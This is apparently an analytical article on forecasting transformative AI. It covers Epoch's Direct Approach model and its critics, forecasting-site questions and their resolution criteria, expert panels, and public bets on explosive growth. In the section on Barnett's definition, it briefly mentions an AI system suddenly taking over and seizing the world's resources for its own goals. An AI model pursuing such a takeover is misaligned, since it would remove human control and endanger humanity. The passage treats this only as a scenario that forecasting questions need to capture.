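Hadshar tested how much the result depended on Epoch's optimism about trends. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had asked 80 superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts about spending on AI and progress in algorithms. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar fed both groups' answers into the Direct Approach model and kept Epoch's other assumptions.

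| | Epoch's 2023 inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The differences in spending growth delayed the dates most. The forecasters submitted their final answers in October 2022, before Epoch published some of the research behind its inputs, and several believed the cost of the largest training runs had levelled off.

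Even with these cautious inputs, the model's probabilities are far above the forecasters' direct answers about TAI, which the question defined as any scenario in which global real GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. That is a lower bar than Cotra's 20–30% growth, but still a measurable economic boom. If the superforecasters had accepted the model's 53% chance of an affordable training run by 2070, and thought such a boom impossible without one, their 3.75% forecast would imply only a 7% chance of the boom by 2070 given affordable training. The experts' equivalent figure is 25%. The forecasters probably also doubted Epoch's compute requirement, which the tournament had not asked about, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from scepticism about AI's economic effects.

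### Objections and replies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant in his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* and recommended publication. He wanted a clearer statement that the result is a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold. That condition is demanding because the worked example extends the law more than seven orders of magnitude beyond the compute used for Chinchilla, the language model DeepMind built to test it. Barnett defended the extrapolation by arguing that similar laws fit many kinds of data and model, often with similar exponents.

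Another critic objected that E is only the lowest loss a particular type of model can reach on a particular dataset, so approaching it need not mean approaching human ability. Barnett replied that E should match the true unpredictability of text if the range of possible models is wide enough, though he conceded that limits such as the length of text a model can consider might prevent this. He added that his method is based on whether people can recognise a model's writing, not on how models compare with people at predicting tokens, which people do badly.

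The reply addresses human prediction, but an error in E could still invalidate the bound. In the worked example, a model passes when its excess loss is 0.017. If E is 0.02 above the true minimum, an ideal judge will always have more evidence than that, and no amount of compute will be enough for the model to pass. Estimates of E are much less precise than this. Epoch's 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law raised the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82.

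Sempere also doubted that human judges behave like slow versions of ideal ones. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it, and real judges sometimes misread which way the evidence points. A model might also write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious slip, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and accuracy.

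Without such measurements, the date depends heavily on the staff poll. Convergence Analysis found that narrowing the 80% range for the slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median from 2033 to 2039, and that a range of 2–5 moved it to 2076. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved it to 2057. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that the choice of k was extremely speculative, but argued that experiments could reduce the uncertainty in a way not possible with biological anchors. They suggested checking the method on games such as chess and Go, where the compute needed to succeed is already known.

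Readers also questioned whether a law derived from internet text applies to science, because an important paper contains something new and most research requires observing the world as well as writing about it. Barnett agreed that data from scientific tasks would be better and suggested adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the compute requirement. He also conceded that he had assumed, but not defended, that TAI would follow once models could reason reliably over long texts, and he called that assumption questionable. This concession matters more than the extra compute, because it means that the Direct Approach is a forecast of machine reasoning and that the economic transformation is only assumed to follow.

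In 2024, Epoch's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's results from a published graph and found that the Chinchilla constants did not fit them. DeepMind had also reported a precision that would have required about 600,000 data points, but it had only around 400. The refit gave A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the requirement in the worked example falls from 2 × 10³¹ to about 10²⁹ FLOP. When Convergence Analysis tried the new constants in an earlier version of Epoch's code, the median moved from 2054 to 2044. That version gives later dates than the interactive model.

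### Where it stands in 2026

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: AI Loops 101* a newer figure from the New York Times, which put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028.

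A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 20,000 times smaller than the worked example requires, but that requirement is for 2022 algorithms. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, the run is worth about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2022 terms and the gap is about 250-fold. Training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, and if both trends continued, the gap would close in roughly two years. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gap has almost closed, but with the original constants and a slowdown factor of 10, it is still more than ten-million-fold. The method therefore allows a threshold that is very near or many years away, depending on the result of an experiment with human judges that would cost far less than a training run.

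Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text. The Chinchilla law describes only the text-prediction stage. Post-training can also reward a model for correct answers that look nothing like a human's, and the Direct Approach does not count those answers.

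GATE, a newer model that Epoch released in 2025, simulates how effective compute increases the share of tasks that AI can perform, how this automation raises output, and how the extra output pays for more compute. The Direct Approach leaves out these economic steps. GATE does not give a single arrival date for TAI.

The AI Futures Model, from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, first forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A simplified version from mid-2026 extrapolates how much AI speeds up the engineers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, estimated that they were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times unaided speed. The gain must then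 grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in the first half of 2028. The full model also forecasts a later milestone, AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team's dates assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, and neither milestone requires the economy to have changed.

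## 2020 to 2026: turning transformative AI into questions that can be settled

To score a TAI forecast, someone must first turn it into a question with a date, a measure and a judge. The phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" includes none of these. Since 2020, forecasting sites, survey organisers and people betting their own money have tried to supply them, and each attempt slightly changes the event being forecast.

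### Obstacles

Cotra's growth test depends on hypothetical growth, which no statistical office can report. The Metaculus user nostramus quoted her definition in the background to a question about actual growth: how long before or after AGI will world GDP first be 25% higher than in every previous year? Anyone can check this in published figures, but software that could cause such growth no longer counts if regulators keep it out of use.

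Even if growth sped up, a judge might have to decide whether AI was the cause. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, and it has grown far more than that since 1940. Computers contributed to much of the later growth, so a generous judge could rule that existing software already qualifies.

Recessions cause a simpler problem. If output falls by 20% one year and recovers the next, the recovery counts as 25% growth although the economy is no bigger than before the recession. Carefully written questions therefore compare output with its previous peak.

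GDP could also miss the change, for example if AI gave people valuable things for free. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet meant to allow for this. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output, measured "conceptually, as opposed to officially", meets a set condition in any year up to 2044. Caplan, the other bettor, decides whether it plausibly did, so the outcome does not depend on flawed official statistics.

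Finally, AI might cause human extinction, leaving nobody to settle the question. Caplan (2017) dealt with this in his bet with Yudkowsky by paying first. Yudkowsky received $100 immediately and must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 2030. A forecasting site can't pay in advance, so its users gain nothing from correctly predicting extinction. This may be one reason Metaculus users give extinction within five years of AGI only a 1% chance.

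Many question writers have settled on a growth threshold. For example, Barnett's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, on the play-money site Manifold, resolves yes if inflation-adjusted GWP in any year before 2043 exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The figures come from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, though Barnett may exclude any he considers unreliable. Growth from any cause counts, but with the world economy growing at 2–3% a year, few things other than TAI seem capable of producing a 30% jump. A growth threshold doesn't capture lock-in, which could come decades before the boom.

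### Barnett's three-part definition

For his own 2023 forecast, published by Epoch AI, Barnett added two further tests. TAI arrives in the first year after 2022 in which at least one of these things happens:

- GWP exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. This covers the explosive growth he expects if AI takes over most human labour.
- World primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. This covers a transformation that GDP statistics fail to record.
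- Fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive. This covers a sudden takeover by a single AI system, which could be catastrophic without raising output or energy use.

The energy test could also capture some AI takeovers that a GDP test would miss. A commenter on Samotsvety's 2023 forecast pointed out that GDP might collapse while AI seized the world's resources for its own goals, and suggested that the gap between a person's GDP and energy forecasts might show how likely they think this is. So far, forecasters seem to expect energy use to lag behind output. In December 2024, the median answer to Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* was 2082, decades later than the site's dates for the equivalent jump in GDP.

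None of the three tests mentions AI, so a pandemic or nuclear war that killed more than seven billion people would count as TAI under this definition.

Barnett has also bet on the first two tests. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Ted Sanders will pay Barnett the value of $4,000 of a stock fund bought in July 2023 if either GWP or energy use passes 130% of its peak by 2043. Otherwise Barnett will pay Sanders the value of $1,000 of the same fund. Barnett breaks even at those odds if he has a 20% chance of winning. He had given TAI a 47% chance over the same period.

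### Whether growth would follow

The model behind Barnett's dates only covers the period up to an affordable training run. One objection is that the first AGI might be expensive and uneven, and need years or decades of improvement before it could raise output by 30% in a year. Treating the training run as sufficient assigns a probability of 100% to the step from the first AGI to that growth.

Barnett replied that his final forecast already allowed for such delays, and that running costs should be manageable. He put the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the price of computing at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Software as efficient as the brain would then cost about $9 an hour to run. In his simple growth model, an economy that reinvests 45% of its output in hardware to run such software grows by more than 30% a year, even without new inventions.

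Most economists expect much less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast US growth under several scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenario specifies what AI can do, but respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

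| Group | Yearly growth 2045–49, no scenario assumed | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

US growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Even the AI experts' 90th-percentile forecast is less than half the 20% growth that Cotra's definition requires. The economists' most common reason was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

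These are five-year averages for one country, so they don't rule out a single year of much faster growth. The historical comparison is also disputable, because earlier technologies still needed workers to use them, while AI in this scenario could replace many of those workers. Karger and colleagues cite a review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. In their own analysis, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better capability forecasts would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

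### Metaculus: several questions, several dates

Metaculus has separate questions about AGI, TAI and growth. Its AGI question is about capability and does not require any economic effect. According to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and score at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions.

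The July 2025 figures below come from Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), and the later ones come from copies kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Question | Median, July 2025 | Median, February 2026 | Forecasters, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | – | April 2033 | about 1,800 |
| TAI | June 2037 | May 2040 | 169 |
| World GDP above 130% of its previous peak | October 2050 | October 2059 | 114 |
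| Time from AGI to world GDP 25% above its previous peak | 4.16 years | 4.07 years | 66 |

The archived copies of the TAI question omit its resolution criteria, so they don't show what would count as TAI or who would decide. Longterm Wiki describes the target as AI that compresses decades of progress into years, but its copy of the question contains no rules that support this description. Barnett is one of the question's two authors, but it may not use his three-part definition.

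The February 2026 TAI median also predates a sharp change in the AGI forecast. In June 2026 the AGI median was still February 2033, but later that year it moved to November 2030.

The two growth questions are hard to reconcile. Adding the median delay of four years to the median AGI date of April 2033 gives 2037, but the 130% question has a median of 2059. Adding medians is only a rough check, because AGI might arrive much later than its median date. But even the upper quartile for the delay, 16.4 years, gives only 2049. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% should add some time, but hardly two decades.

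Differences between forecasters probably explain part of the gap. In autumn 2025, three groups on Metaculus were forecasting almost the same event. The 43 forecasters on *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave an 85% chance that GWP would *not* pass 130% of its peak by 2043, and so a 15% chance that it would. The 114 forecasters on the site's general 130% question gave a 25% chance that this would happen before the end of 2035, according to figures shown beside *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). The 174 forecasters on the 2020 question itself gave a 58% chance of at least 30% growth in some year within 15 years of human-level AI, a forecast that is naturally higher because it is conditional on human-level AI being developed. Traders on Manifold have at times put the chance of GWP passing the 130% mark before 2043 at 45%, three times the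 chance given by forecasters on the Metaculus bet question, which has practically identical wording.

Some of the answers also contradict each other. In August 2026, the median on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* was 11.3% for the fastest single year this century, with an upper quartile of 28.9%, which implies less than a 25% chance of 30% growth in any year before 2101. Yet forecasts on the 130% question had implied at least an even chance of such a year by 2059. Output can't pass 130% of its previous peak without growing at least 30% over the year before, so the chance of 30% growth before 2101 should be at least as high as the chance of passing 130% by 2059. The two snapshots are six months apart, and only 52 people had answered the question about maximum growth. Similarly, the 35 people forecasting average world growth five years after AGI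 gave a median of 7.41%, which is hard to reconcile with 25% growth after about four years.

### Asking a panel

Question writers can also appoint judges. Many entries in *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible forecasting questions, would leave difficult cases to a "resolution council". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, economists and superforecasters, similarly uses its own members as judges.

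In spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, the level of electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. This implies a 35% chance of TAI by 2040 if TAI starts at level 9, or 70% if the Industrial Revolution belongs with electricity at level 8. Muehlhauser's argument that electrification mattered far less than the original Industrial Revolution supports the lower figure.

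LEAP's AGI question has a more precise target. LEAP asks its panel whether more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen included, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

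On the same figures, the chance of a majority by 2039 is about 20% (80% of 25%), well below the 35% for level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because the first figure combines medians and the second is an average. Still, the gap fits Karnofsky's original point that AI might transform the world without matching people at everything.

Having a panel judge the outcome makes a question easier to settle, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the events themselves. LEAP's 2025 report blurred this distinction when it stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. But the experts had estimated what *percentage of LEAP panellists* would choose that scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained why it matters.

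Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid"; if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The share she should expect on average is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If the survey scores answers by squared error, as LEAP does, she should answer 36%, because squared error rewards predicting the average of her distribution. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20%. Both differ from her 23% probability of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is impossible might still answer 23% because they expect 23% of panellists to misjudge it.

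Respondents may not have done any of this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster said he had misread it. So the 23% may mix estimates of a probability with estimates of a share.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The team defended its question about the panel, saying that nobody can objectively score a direct answer about which scenario came true, and said the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report might be sound, but recommended first asking directly for the probability, then adding questions about the panel for scoring.

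Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress is partly a forecast of the panel's choice. The growth forecasts under the rapid scenario don't depend on the panel's choice, because respondents had to assume that the scenario had come true.

### The August 2026 growth bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet meant to be settled with official data. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on very fast US growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At these 4 to 1 odds, the bet favours the first side if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

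They win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year earlier, so a rebound from a recession counts only if it takes GDP per person at least 15% above the old high. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

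The bet settles as soon as a qualifying figure appears, or in early 2034 if none has. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the result. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will decide any dispute. Payments rise with inflation, and Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations.

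Despite its title, the bet doesn't require anyone to show that AI caused the growth. A win for MacAskill's side, which bet on fast growth, would be strong evidence of an extraordinary boom in the United States, but the bet's 15% threshold is below the 20–30% world growth in Cotra's definition. A loss wouldn't rule out TAI. AI might have made a transformation inevitable before its effects reached the economy, or the boom might have started outside the United States. Growth could also be very fast and still miss the threshold. At 14% a year, output per person would reach two and a half times its starting level in seven years, and MacAskill's side would still lose.
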